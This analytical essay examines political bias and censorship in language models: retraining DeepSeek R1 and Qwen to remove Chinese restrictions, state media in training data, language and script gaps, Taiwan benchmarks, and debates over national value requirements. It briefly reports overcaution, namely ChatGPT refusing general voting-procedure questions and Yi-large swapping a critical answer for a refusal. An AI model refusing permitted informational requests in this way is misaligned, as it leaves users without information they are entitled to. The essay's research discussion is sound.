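In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 came close to the best American reasoning models at a much lower cost, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Its refusals and stock answers were in the downloadable weights, so running a private copy didn't remove them. Perplexity, an American AI search company, wanted to use R1 in its products. In a blog post quoted by eWeek, its team wrote that it couldn't use the model "without first mitigating its bias and censorship".

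Perplexity gave R1 further training on sensitive subjects and released the result as an open-weight model called R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. According to its model card, *R1 1776*, the aim was to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship while preserving R1's ability to reason.

To measure the result, Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 test examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely the model was to evade a question or give an "overly sanitized" answer. R1 1776 also performed about as well as the original on the company's tests of mathematics and reasoning. This is consistent with the experiment by Naseh and colleagues, who added a restriction to a small Qwen model with almost no loss in mathematics and science. It seems fairly easy to add or remove political restrictions without much effect on general ability.

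Perplexity chose the subjects, designed the judges and had a product to promote, so its test is weaker evidence than an independent one. A low rate of evasion also can't establish that the model is "unbiased, accurate, and factual", as the company describes it. A model that answered every question about Tibet with a one-sided attack on the Chinese government would be biased without being evasive.

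### Retrained Qwen models

Alibaba's Qwen models have far more derivatives than R1. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) reports that Alibaba had counted 40 million downloads by September 2024 and later claimed 300 million, along with more than 100,000 derivative models. According to *Guided Intelligence*, published by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, 39 percent of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 started from Qwen. Most of their developers probably wanted a better programming assistant or customer-service bot and gave little thought to how the model answers questions about Taiwan.

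An early informal test suggested that some retraining could remove the restrictions almost entirely. Willison (2024) describes how Leonard Lin questioned Qwen 2 about Taiwan. The model called Taiwan an inseparable part of China when Lin asked about Taiwan's political status, but in response to "tell me about Taiwan", it described a territory that had governed itself since 1949. Lin then tried several models from the Dolphin family of fine-tunes and found little or no sign of the Chinese restrictions.

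In October 2026 tests by Vals AI, Ozerov found that some fine-tunes of Qwen leaned less pro-China than the original and endorsed official positions less often, but the original lean could "still creep out". The developers had changed how the models usually answered without replacing everything the models had learned.

Several explanations are plausible. Retraining on a list of sensitive subjects may not reach related subjects missing from it. Some of the lean may come from the pre-training text rather than the fine-tuning that taught the model to refuse. A model may also answer differently when the wording or setting is unlike the retraining examples. Vals's published results don't show which is right.

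A model's lean can also vary by language. Ozerov found that most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and that the differences were much larger in Chinese models. A developer who retrained and tested a model only in English could therefore believe the lean had gone, while a Chinese-speaking user in Malaysia still got slanted answers. Counting refusals wouldn't reveal this. In Lin's test, Qwen 2 refused over 80 percent less often in Chinese than in English, but some of its Chinese replies were lectures or nationalist propaganda.

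Developers can also change a model's answers without retraining it, as Vals showed by naming a company's country in the system prompt. A system prompt is cheaper than fine-tuning, but its effect is lost when the next developer leaves it out.

### Singapore's SEA-LION

Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore, develops a family of models called SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. One variant is built on Qwen. AI Singapore aimed to improve language ability and regional knowledge, not to remove Chinese restrictions, and its benchmark, SEA-HELM, reflects that aim. A model could score well on Thai grammar and Indonesian customs while still giving Qwen's answers about Taiwan.

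Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Western startups, sovereign-AI projects such as Singapore’s Qwen-based SEA-LION variant*, argues that such projects import "a Chinese state layer by default". The essay lists Claude as its author. Its claim about SEA-LION is plausible given the Vals results, but it remains a hypothesis until someone tests the model. How much of Qwen's politics remains would depend on whether the developers started from a base model or a finished assistant, and on their own training data.

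The answer matters in Southeast Asia because some of China's official positions concern the region directly. A student in Manila or Hanoi might ask a SEA-LION model who owns the Spratly Islands, which China, the Philippines, Vietnam and others claim in whole or in part. A model that had kept the Chinese position would present China's claim as fact, and one trained only on Philippine newspapers would do the same with the Philippine claim. An Overton answer would set out all the claims and mention the 2016 arbitration ruling against China, which China rejects.

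### A wider range of views or a new default

Retraining can stop a model from endorsing the official position without making it pluralistic. The invented figures below show a Chinese model's answers to 100 political questions before retraining and two possible results afterwards. The average lean uses Vals's scale, on which an answer that endorses the official position scores +1, a mixed answer 0 and a critical answer −1.

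| Illustrative model | Endorses the official position | Sets out several views | Rejects the official position | Average lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 20 | 10 | +0.6 |
| Retrained to explain several views | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Retrained to oppose the official line | 10 | 10 | 80 | −0.7 |

The rate of endorsement falls from 70 to 10 percent in both retrained models. Neither refuses to answer, so both would also do well on a test of evasion like Perplexity's. But the model that opposes the official line presents several views less often than the original model did. A buyer who looked only for the lowest pro-China lean would choose it over the pluralistic model.

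R1 1776 very probably discusses more subjects than R1, which is a gain because a model has to discuss a subject before it can present a range of views on it. But neither Perplexity's test nor Vals's can show whether R1 1776 presents that range. Perplexity trained the model to stop avoiding answers that the Chinese government dislikes, and American developers and annotators may have their own idea of what a complete answer contains.

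Steering would be a good way to test whether the developers have replaced one default with another. A tester could ask the retrained model for the views of a pensioner who credits the Party with lifting a village out of poverty, a Maoist who thinks the Party has betrayed the workers, and a Uyghur exile. People who hold these views would then judge the answers. A strong case for the exile and a caricature of the pensioner would show that they had. No such test of R1 1776 or the Qwen fine-tunes seems to exist.

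However a retrained model behaves, publishing its weights helps pluralism in one respect, because others can correct the model or make a version with a different outlook. The model card for R1 1776 lists 11 further fine-tunes. A user who dislikes the Emirati version of ChatGPT can't alter it in this way.

### Who can choose

Developers abroad gain most from open weights. They can keep a Chinese model as it is, retrain it or build on a version that someone else has retrained. Their customers benefit only if the developer knows about the restrictions and thinks removing them is worth the effort. People who use an unmodified Qwen model through an airline's help page haven't chosen how it answers questions about Taiwan, and most will never ask it any.

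In the UAE, members of the public can still use the global ChatGPT, within the limits of Emirati law. Government employees may have to use the version their employer provides. Residents could also run an open-weight model on their own computers. Albergotti expects governments to struggle to control models small enough to run on a smartphone, especially if dissidents fine-tune and share them.

The size of R1 1776 limits who can run it on their own computer. Its 671 billion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, take up about 1,340 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. Compressed copies need less. Much smaller models also exist, but they usually know less about obscure events and small communities, which members of minorities often want to ask about.

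No company could lawfully offer R1 1776 to the public in China if the model's answers broke the value requirement. A university or company might use it internally, since the Interim Measures cover only services for the public, but this would help only people who already have access to such an institution. A private citizen would need the weights, suitable hardware and the skill to run the model, and would still risk punishment for publishing a forbidden answer. A Uyghur student in Germany can therefore choose a Chinese model retrained to discuss Xinjiang, while relatives in Xinjiang who rely on approved chatbots cannot.

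## State media in the training data of models built elsewhere

The Chinese government can influence the training data of an American chatbot used by a Uyghur student in Germany, even though the chatbot's developer isn't subject to China's value requirements. Developers train their models largely on web text, and a government that controls the press shapes much of the web text in its country's language. State outlets publish large amounts of free official text, while censors delete critical text or deter people from writing it. A developer who collects whatever is available therefore takes in more of the government's views and fewer of its opponents'.

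*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports six studies on this. In one, an experiment, the researchers changed a model's training data and measured the effect. The other five trace official text in training data or compare models' answers, so they can reveal a pattern but can't establish its cause.

### Official text in training data

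The first study examined CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. The researchers searched its Chinese documents for five-word sequences that also appear in state-coordinated media, which is news that the Chinese state scripts or curates. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. The match rate was up to 24 percent among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, so official text makes up a much larger share of the training data on Chinese politics than of the Chinese data overall.

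OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their training data secret, so the second study tested commercial models indirectly. The researchers gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3 to 10 percent of these phrases correctly, at least as high a rate as for phrases from ordinary web pages. This is good evidence that the models were trained on the official wording, but it doesn't show that the wording affected their political answers.

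Much official text reaches the training data without its source attached. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), co-author Brandon Stewart describes how the same phrasing passes through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like ordinary information. A count by web address supports this. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that only 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages in another training collection came from state media websites. The two collections differ, but copies on other websites would explain much of the gap between 0.2 and 1.64 percent.

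State media's share is much higher in some languages with little text online:

| Language | Share of web pages from state media | Share of those pages from state-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Kazakh | 5.3% | 68.0% |

Li and colleagues also count independent public broadcasters, such as those that publish in Norwegian and Māori, so a high share isn't necessarily a sign of propaganda. The controlled Uyghur pages may not all come from China. The US-funded Radio Free Asia also publishes in Uyghur, and the database behind these figures has classed its parent agency as state-controlled since 2025.

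The English data has also changed, with controlled outlets supplying 39 percent of state-media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. The latest jump happened mainly because independent publishers began to block the programs that collect web text. All state media together still made up only about 0.2 percent of English pages in 2025, so the rest of the English text dilutes their influence.

### The training experiment

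In their third study, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, additional pre-training on Chinese state-coordinated media. After only 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80 percent of comparisons. Had the training had no effect, the figure would have been about 50 percent. Training on other Chinese text produced fewer pro-government answers, so additional Chinese text alone doesn't explain the shift.

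Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an essay by the same researchers, gives an example. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model replied that it was, with power concentrated in the central government. After the additional training, it replied that China was a democratic country. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, and was weaker in English.

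The experiment shows that official text can cause a model to favour a government, but not how much this happens in commercial models. The researchers added the official documents last and, as they acknowledge, recently added text has more influence. Ordinary pre-training mixes the same documents with billions of others, and later fine-tuning may weaken or strengthen their effect.

### Different answers in different languages

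If training on official text has affected commercial models in the same way, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Nine people compared answers to the same questions without knowing which language each answer came from, and judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 75.3 percent of comparisons. The difference also appeared with questions from real users and was larger in larger models. Similar differences appeared for questions about Russia and North Korea.

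The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to most of the world's speakers of its main language. This excluded languages such as Arabic and Spanish, which many countries share. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its language favoured the government compared with the answers in English. In countries with a free press, the answers differed little, and in some cases the local-language answers were slightly less favourable.

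By the time Nature published the paper, companies had retired most of the models it covered. The researchers repeated their analyses with newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, and the findings held, according to Good Authority. GPT-5.5's answers in the languages of countries such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam still favoured those in power.

This result across countries is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press may also have less text online or more citizens who support the government. The comparison also uses English as its baseline, and English text about Turkmenistan may come mostly from foreign critics. An answer more favorable to the government than the English one could therefore be closer to or further from what many Turkmens think.

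The language gap Ozerov found in Vals AI's October 2026 tests fits this pattern. Most models, including American ones, favoured China more in Simplified Chinese than in English, and the gap was larger in Chinese models. Training data alone would hardly explain the larger gap, since American developers also train on Chinese web text. Chinese developers probably restrict their models most thoroughly in the language officials use to test them. Pan and Xu also found that every model they tested, Chinese or American, refused more often in Chinese than in English.

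### The same language in two scripts

A question can change slightly in translation, which makes comparisons between Chinese and English less reliable. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing Chinese written in Simplified characters, used mostly in mainland China, with Chinese written in Traditional characters, used mostly in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A sentence can have the same words and grammar in both, but a model receives different character codes.

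Between November 2024 and January 2025, the researchers asked seven American models to "tell me about" more than 1,100 sensitive subjects, including censored keywords and people China had detained for political reasons. They also asked about 491 random nouns as a control. When they asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT described festivals, music and farming, and mentioned only "tense relations" with Han people. When they asked in Traditional characters, it described camps, surveillance and genocide.

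The researchers measured such differences with a classifier trained to distinguish articles in Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, from articles in Chinese Wikipedia. It correctly sorted 91 percent of a separate set of news articles. For GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and two Gemini models, it marked significantly more Simplified than Traditional answers as resembling censored text. Llama also showed a significant difference for the random nouns, so its result may have little to do with censorship. For two Claude models, the classifier marked almost no Simplified answers but many Traditional ones.

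Ahmed and colleagues conclude that all seven models showed some censorship bias. This is too strong, because they counted any significant difference in refusals as evidence, regardless of which script had more refusals. The models refused 9,835 times in Traditional characters and 7,850 times in Simplified ones, the opposite of what one would expect from censored training data. The evidence is better for GPT-4o and the Gemini models than for the other four. Vals also found slightly more pro-China answers in Simplified than in Traditional characters, so newer models still differ between scripts.

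### A benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", in Traditional Chinese and English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, passed an answer only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government.

The paper states that 15 models showed a language bias, but its results table shows a difference for only 12. Of the ten American models, six scored lower in Chinese, one scored lower in English and three scored the same in both. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, for example, each passed eight questions in Chinese and all ten in English.

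Three Chinese models did worse in English than in Traditional Chinese. DeepSeek Chat had the largest gap, passing five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko suggests that Chinese companies may have trained their models to spread propaganda abroad, but accepts that this is speculative. A simpler possibility is that the models adjust their answers because Traditional characters suggest a user in Taiwan. Ko didn't test Simplified Chinese, so these results don't contradict those of Vals.

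With only ten questions, most of the gaps could be due to chance. Ko reports a statistically significant gap only for DeepSeek Chat (p = 0.046), using an approximation that is unreliable for small samples. The exact test gives p = 0.125, because only four questions had different results in the two languages, and all four could plausibly differ in the same direction by chance.

The scoring also penalizes Overton pluralism. An answer fails automatically if it contains certain phrases, including "One China principle", even when it only reports Beijing's position. Some American models failed in Chinese because they described the People's Republic of China's view more often than they did in English. A model that set out both governments' claims could therefore score worse than one that presented only Taiwan's. The benchmark measures agreement with Taiwan's position, much as an official Chinese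 test would measure agreement with Beijing's.

### Whether models adapt to the expected user

The language gaps may instead arise because a model treats Simplified Chinese as a sign that the user lives in mainland China and gives the answer it predicts such a user wants. Ozerov cites Chen and colleagues, who found that models form internal estimates of a user's traits and that changing these estimates changes the answers. The Vals experiment with system prompts also supports this explanation, since some models favoured China more when told that a company there was using them.

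The comparisons of languages and scripts cannot rule this out, because language and script are both clues to where the user lives. The training experiment is better evidence for the role of data, because the answers changed after the additional training even though the questions contained the same clues.

Both explanations can be true, because a model has to learn somewhere what a mainland user supposedly wants to hear, and official text is one likely source. A tester could separate the two explanations by asking in Simplified Chinese while stating that the user lives in Canada. If the gap disappeared, adaptation to the user would be the main cause, but if it remained, the language itself would matter more.

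Better training data would help if the model was trained on too little criticism in Chinese. If the model can produce this criticism but leaves it out of its answers to some users, fine-tuning it to give everyone the same range of views would probably help more.

### Who gets the narrower range

A value requirement restricts the models in a state's own market, but state media in training data can affect anyone who uses the state's language, wherever they live. Chinese speakers in Singapore and Malaysia, who also use Simplified characters, may get answers closer to Beijing's position even though their own governments never asked for such answers.

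Exiles may be affected most. Ahmed and colleagues point out that people in the Chinese diaspora mostly read Chinese-language news from outside the mainland, and expect that they choose foreign chatbots for the same reason. No study has yet examined how the diaspora uses chatbots, so this remains a prediction. If it is right, an asylum seeker using an American chatbot could encounter some of the information controls they had fled. A dissident in Shanghai who gets past the national firewall to reach ChatGPT could encounter them too.

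Neither of the two answers about the Uyghurs achieved Overton pluralism, because neither gave the full range of views. The Simplified Chinese answer left out the accusations of persecution, while the Traditional Chinese answer included them but didn't explain the Chinese government's account. A user who can read only one of the two scripts has no easy way to learn what the other answer contains.

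Steerable pluralism may suffer too. If a user asks in Turkmen for the case against Turkmenistan's government, a model trained on few texts by Turkmen dissidents may draw on English sources and give the arguments of foreign critics rather than those of the dissidents. For distributional pluralism, text from a censored country is as poor a guide to public opinion as a survey of people who fear punishment, because it records only what people could safely publish.

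Unlike a value requirement, biased training data leaves the developer free to correct the model. Good Authority reports no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models this way, though the researchers expect them to try. In an interview for Radio Free Asia's *AI 听谁的？* (2026), Ahmed also said the effect on American models was probably unintended.

### Remedies

Developers could remove official text before training, but none of these studies tested that. Waight and colleagues added official text to a model's training data and never trained one without it. A filter based on web addresses would miss the many copies on other sites. It would also leave less text in small languages, since removing all state-controlled outlets would delete about a tenth of the Uyghur pages. Filtering wouldn't restore the criticism that censors deleted.

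Adding independent text would address that loss more directly. Chinese developers have little freedom to add it, because their national standard rules out sources with too much forbidden content. Developers elsewhere face other obstacles. Many independent publishers block crawlers from collecting their pages, and Ko argues that Taiwan's copyright law, which includes criminal penalties, discourages companies from training on Taiwanese text.

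When Ahmed and colleagues asked their questions in English and told the models to answer in Chinese, the difference between the scripts shrank in most models but didn't disappear.

Li and colleagues asked four models from 2024 which country owned each of 251 disputed territories, in the languages of the countries involved. When a model could look up only the state media of the country whose language the question was in, its answers varied more between languages. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which states write mainly for foreigners. As a remedy, the researchers tried giving the model the state media of all the rival countries. This made its answers more consistent, but they also agreed least with Wikipedia, the study's measure of accuracy.

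That experiment required the model to name a single owner, so it can't show whether a mixture of rival state media would improve Overton pluralism. The mixture would also leave out people no government represents, such as members of a local minority who reject both claims.

Checking a model in several languages can reveal a gap, but equal scores aren't enough. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 failed all ten of Ko's questions in both languages, so they were perfectly consistent. Ko therefore multiplies consistency by the lower of the two scores:

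quality-adjusted consistency = C × min(score in Chinese, score in English)

C is the share of questions with the same result in both languages. The two Chinese models score 1 × 0 = 0. GPT-5.2 passed every question in both languages, so it scores 1 × 1 = 1.

A test of Overton pluralism could use the same formula but score how well an answer covers people's actual views, rather than whether it acknowledges Taiwan's sovereignty. A model would then score well only if it explained the range of views in both languages. Ahmed told Radio Free Asia that this kind of checking shouldn't be left mainly to individual users, and that governments, civil society and independent researchers should all scrutinise developers' choices.

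## Arguments for and against national value requirements

Every chatbot reflects somebody's choices about values, including unintended ones made when a developer collects text from the web. Defenders of value requirements conclude that each nation should make these choices for the AI its people use. Opponents call this censorship. Others accept that every society limits speech and ask which limits are justified.

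### The case for national models

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that AI should not reflect "the culture of one country only" and should respect every country's sovereignty and cultural diversity. Vladimir Putin made a similar case in his November speech. Kommersant reports that he asked public authorities and scientific, arts and cultural institutions to digitise more material for training Russian models, and said that the sovereignty of "our thinking" was at stake. Businesses make the argument too. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) quotes the chipmaker Nvidia, which profits when every country builds its own models, as saying that sovereign AI codifies "your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history".

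National models can make the world's AI more pluralistic. Suppose two countries of equal size disagree about whether adults must support their elderly parents: 70 percent of people say yes in one country, and 70 percent say no in the other. A single global model that always answers yes matches the views of half the people across both countries. Two national models that each give the local majority's answer match the views of 70 percent.

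The remaining 30 percent in each country still have no domestic model that reflects their views. Only the other country's model does, and they can't use it if it is unavailable or their government blocks it.

A model can match national opinion exactly and still misrepresent every group in the country. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, one in which 80 percent prefer option A and one in which 20 percent do. If a model swaps the two figures, its national average is still correct at 50 percent, but its distance from each group is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

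One argument for national models is that they serve languages that American companies neglect. This benefit is real, but it doesn't depend on a value requirement. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes India's state-backed work on multilingual models and translation, and lists norms as one of four pillars of AI sovereignty, alongside data, computing power and models. A government can invest in the other three without prescribing opinions.

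Governments also weaken the sovereignty argument when they export their models. The Global AI Governance Initiative, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' social systems. Yet Chinese models used abroad often repeat the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. According to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026), Russia wants to export its state-controlled approach. A country that replaced an American model with a Russian one would still be using a model that reflects another country's values.

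The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes a democratic version of the argument in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024). Abiri proposes that a political community write the principles for its AI, drawing on its own history and commitments, and debate them in public. This answers the objection about minorities only if minorities can take part and criticise the result. Sovereignty determines which state may make the rules in a territory, but it doesn't show that the state represents everyone who lives there.

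### Alignment methods as tools of censorship

Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that the training that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. Alignment methods work regardless of who chooses the model's values, so better methods also give censors better control, and a state can force companies to use them. Ball and Hackemann cite journalists who saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

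One objection is that governments can censor AI without alignment, by banning foreign models. But a ban is easier to notice than reframing, and a government that uses both can block the alternatives and supply a convincing substitute.

In *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, Wang and Göksel go further and call all alignment censorship. They define censorship as any intentional suppression of content in an information system by states or corporations, and accept that it isn't always objectionable. Their definition draws attention to who controls a model, but it covers both filtering out bomb recipes and filtering out dissent, so it can't show which is wrong.

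Ball and Hackemann use a narrower test. They count alignment as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors to the detriment of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. The second condition applies to companies as well as states.

Defenders of value requirements can point out that private companies choose their models' values without any public mandate. Wang and Göksel report that before the 2024 US election, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse general questions about voting procedures. The company may have wanted to avoid spreading errors, but no voter or legislature had approved the rule. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that such companies exercise public power without public authorisation. Internal appeals don't solve this problem. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's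 decisions on posts, can make those decisions fairer, but it doesn't justify Meta's power to make them.

This reply supports democratic control of AI companies more than it supports the Chinese or Russian rules. A law made by a parliament that voters can replace has a public mandate that a company's policy lacks. State control doesn't provide that mandate where citizens can't remove the government or safely criticise it. Users can also leave a company for a competitor, if one exists, but they can't escape a rule that binds every lawful service.

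Abiri defines legitimacy as the public's belief that those in power exercise it rightfully. By this definition alone, a popular censor could be legitimate, even if people approve of it partly because they never hear the objections. Abiri's proposals guard against this by requiring public rules, reasons people can understand, and impartial review of disputed decisions.

### The human rights tests

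The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty from 1966, provides a way to judge individual limits on speech. Article 19 protects people's freedom to seek, receive and share information. It therefore protects a chatbot's developers and users, though not the chatbot itself. A government may restrict this freedom only if the restriction passes three tests:

- **Legality:** a public law sets out the restriction precisely enough for people to know what it forbids, and doesn't give officials unlimited discretion.
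- **Legitimate aim:** the restriction protects other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.
- **Necessity and proportionality:** the restriction addresses a real threat, no milder measure would be enough, and the harm to free speech isn't excessive.

The Covenant binds Russia and the United States, though the United States declared when it ratified in 1992 that people can't rely on these articles directly in American courts. China signed in 1998 but has never ratified, so its only duty under the treaty is not to defeat its purpose. The tests can therefore be used to assess China's AI rules, but they don't bind China. Ball and Hackemann refer instead to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which virtually all states have endorsed but which isn't a treaty.

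| Test | China's rules for public chatbots | Russia's check for official status | US purchasing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | Fail on terms such as "national image" and on unpublished official tests | Doubtful unless developers can read the reference answers | "Ideological" is undefined |
| Legitimate aim | Preventing ethnic hatred passes, protecting the nation's image doesn't | Supporting industry is legitimate, but patriotism is not a listed reason to restrict speech | Buying a suitable product is legitimate |
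| Necessity and proportionality | Fail, because officials can hold back any public chatbot over lawful criticism | Depends on how many uses the state reserves for approved models | Probably pass, because companies can sell other models to the public |

Refusing a subsidy restricts speech much less than banning a product, so Russia could defend a values check that affected only state support. But the check also covers compliance with Russian legislation, including the law against "discrediting" the armed forces. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has said that states should not prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army. A reference answer that enforced this law would be open to the same objection.

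Article 27 bars states from denying members of ethnic, religious and linguistic minorities the right to enjoy their culture, practise their religion or use their language with other members of their group. It doesn't protect political dissenters, who have to rely on Article 19. It also doesn't clearly oblige a state to make private chatbots present a minority's opinions. A violation would be easier to establish if a state excluded a community from the models it required people to use. For example, Russia banned the Jehovah's Witnesses' organisations as extremist in 2017. If Russian schools could use only approved models that had to describe the group's worship as extremism, the state would be extending the ban into the classroom.

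The US purchasing rules don't deny any minority its culture or language, so they raise few problems under Article 27. China isn't bound by Article 27, but it has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which gives similar protection to children from minorities. Tibetan children therefore have a stronger treaty claim to use Tibetan than their parents do.

### Germany's ban on Holocaust denial

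A defender of China's rules might ask why China may not forbid separatist arguments when Germany also forbids people from expressing certain views. Section 130 of the German criminal code sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison for publicly approving of, denying or playing down the Nazi genocide in a way likely to disturb the public peace.

One difference is that Holocaust denial is a factual claim about one of the best-documented events in history, while no historical record can establish whether Tibetans should have more autonomy or whether patriotism should come before conscience. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if it can be conclusively verified, so a model with Overton pluralism doesn't have to present denial as a reasonable alternative. A chatbot in Germany can still explain what deniers claim and how the evidence refutes it, since the law exempts teaching,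 research and reporting on history. The ban mainly affects steerable pluralism, because a user who asks for a persuasive denial would probably get a refusal.

The German law also isn't a value requirement, because it doesn't require anyone to affirm a doctrine, and a developer can release a chatbot without first proving that it expresses approved views. Prosecutors have to prove a specific offence, and independent courts sometimes reject their case. In 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court let a conviction for Holocaust denial stand but overturned one for playing down Nazi crimes, because the lower courts hadn't shown a threat to the public peace.

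Russia's experience shows that narrow wording isn't enough to protect accurate statements. A 2014 law forbids denying the findings of the Nuremberg tribunal, much as Germany's does, but it also forbids knowingly false claims about Soviet conduct in the Second World War. In 2016 a court in Perm fined Vladimir Luzgin for reposting the claim that the Soviet Union and Germany had jointly attacked Poland in 1939. Both armies invaded Poland that September, yet Russia's Supreme Court upheld the fine. A chatbot that described the invasion accurately could conflict with the same law.

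Germany's ban on Holocaust denial remains open to criticism. The Human Rights Committee has said that laws punishing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. But in 1996 it accepted France's conviction of the Holocaust denier Robert Faurisson, because his statements could encourage antisemitism. A ban is easier to defend when courts connect it to hatred against a particular group than when they punish statements only for being false. In 2022 Germany extended its law to the denial of other genocides and of war crimes where this could incite hatred or violence. Some of these events are less thoroughly documented than the Holocaust, so courts will have to be more careful about what they treat as settled.

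Germany would overstep if it made every chatbot pass a test of democratic values. Even if most Germans approved of the values, the test could exclude monarchists, anarchists and religious communities that reject party politics.

### Who decides what is "reasonable"

Sorensen and colleagues' definition of Overton pluralism gives criteria for a reasonable answer but doesn't specify who should apply them. A censor, a company and a citizens' assembly could all use the definition and disagree about which answers are reasonable.

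Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping its answers and keeping those above a minimum level of support. For a group G and a threshold t, the window of reasonable answers to a question x would be:

W(x) = {y : share of G that supports y ≥ t}

Suppose a religious minority makes up 4 percent of a country, and three quarters of its members, or 3 percent of the population, want their own school holidays. If a view needs 5 percent support to count as reasonable, this one qualifies when support is measured within the minority but not when it is measured across the nation. Lowering the threshold to 2 percent would admit the view nationally, along with any conspiracy theory that 2 percent of people believe. Evidence could rule out the conspiracy theory, but it can't determine whether the minority should have its holidays.

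In *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) ask for whom an answer has to be reasonable, and propose that models reason from social roles instead of listing opinions. In a hospital dispute, for example, a model could represent the clinician, the administrator and the patient's advocate. This would make each view easier to understand, but somebody still has to choose the roles, which Ratto and colleagues call a governance decision.

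Another proposal is to allow pluralism only where it is consistent with a minimum set of values. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) welcomes adaptation to local context, such as assuming the right country's law when a user asks whether a contract is enforceable, but rejects extending pluralism to values that violate this minimum. However, a government can describe its own doctrine as the minimum.

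Either experts or the people affected could set the boundary. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) concludes that either approach alone may not be enough. Since reasonable people disagree about values, experts can't prove that their choice is correct. Giving everyone affected a say could provide a political justification instead, but outvoted people may still feel coerced.

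It is also uncertain whether the public would choose better. Steingrüber and Baum discuss Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, if they judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of 101 voters has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time, but this falls to about 2 percent if propaganda reduces each voter's chance to 40 percent. The theorem also applies only if the question has a correct answer, which is disputed for many questions about values.

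### Giving the public or communities control

AI companies have already asked the public what principles their models should follow. *Positive Alignment* describes a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 demographically representative people help draft a constitution for an Anthropic model. The model trained on it showed less social bias and performed equally well on benchmarks. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and changed parts of its Model Spec, but it rejected some requests, including custom political content, because of the risks, according to *Positive Alignment*.

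Asking the public for input doesn't necessarily give it any power. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, point out that Anthropic adopted only one of the publicly chosen principles in later models, although the company acknowledged that the public's constitution overlapped little with its own. A representative sample can also leave small groups with almost no influence. Uyghurs are about 0.8 percent of China's population, so a sample of 1,000 people would include about eight of them. To represent minorities, the process would need to give them extra seats or a way to record dissent.

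Peter and Devlin also discuss a proposal by the researcher Kush Varshney to let communities train their own additions to a shared model. The method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + BA

For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, the community could train two smaller matrices, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), whose product is added to the original weights. It would train about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The community could license this addition and later withdraw permission to use it. This would suit steerable pluralism, since users could select a community's perspective. But a community's leaders might leave out its own dissenters, and people who used only one addition could end up in an echo chamber.

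For election advice, Peter and Devlin prefer a shared system with Overton pluralism. Parties, citizens and independent monitors would help design it, and a public institution could settle disputes. This works only if the institution admits real opposition. *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power* (Peter, 2025) suggests that governments could realign models themselves. This carries the same risk, because taking control from a company doesn't decentralise it if a ministry keeps it.

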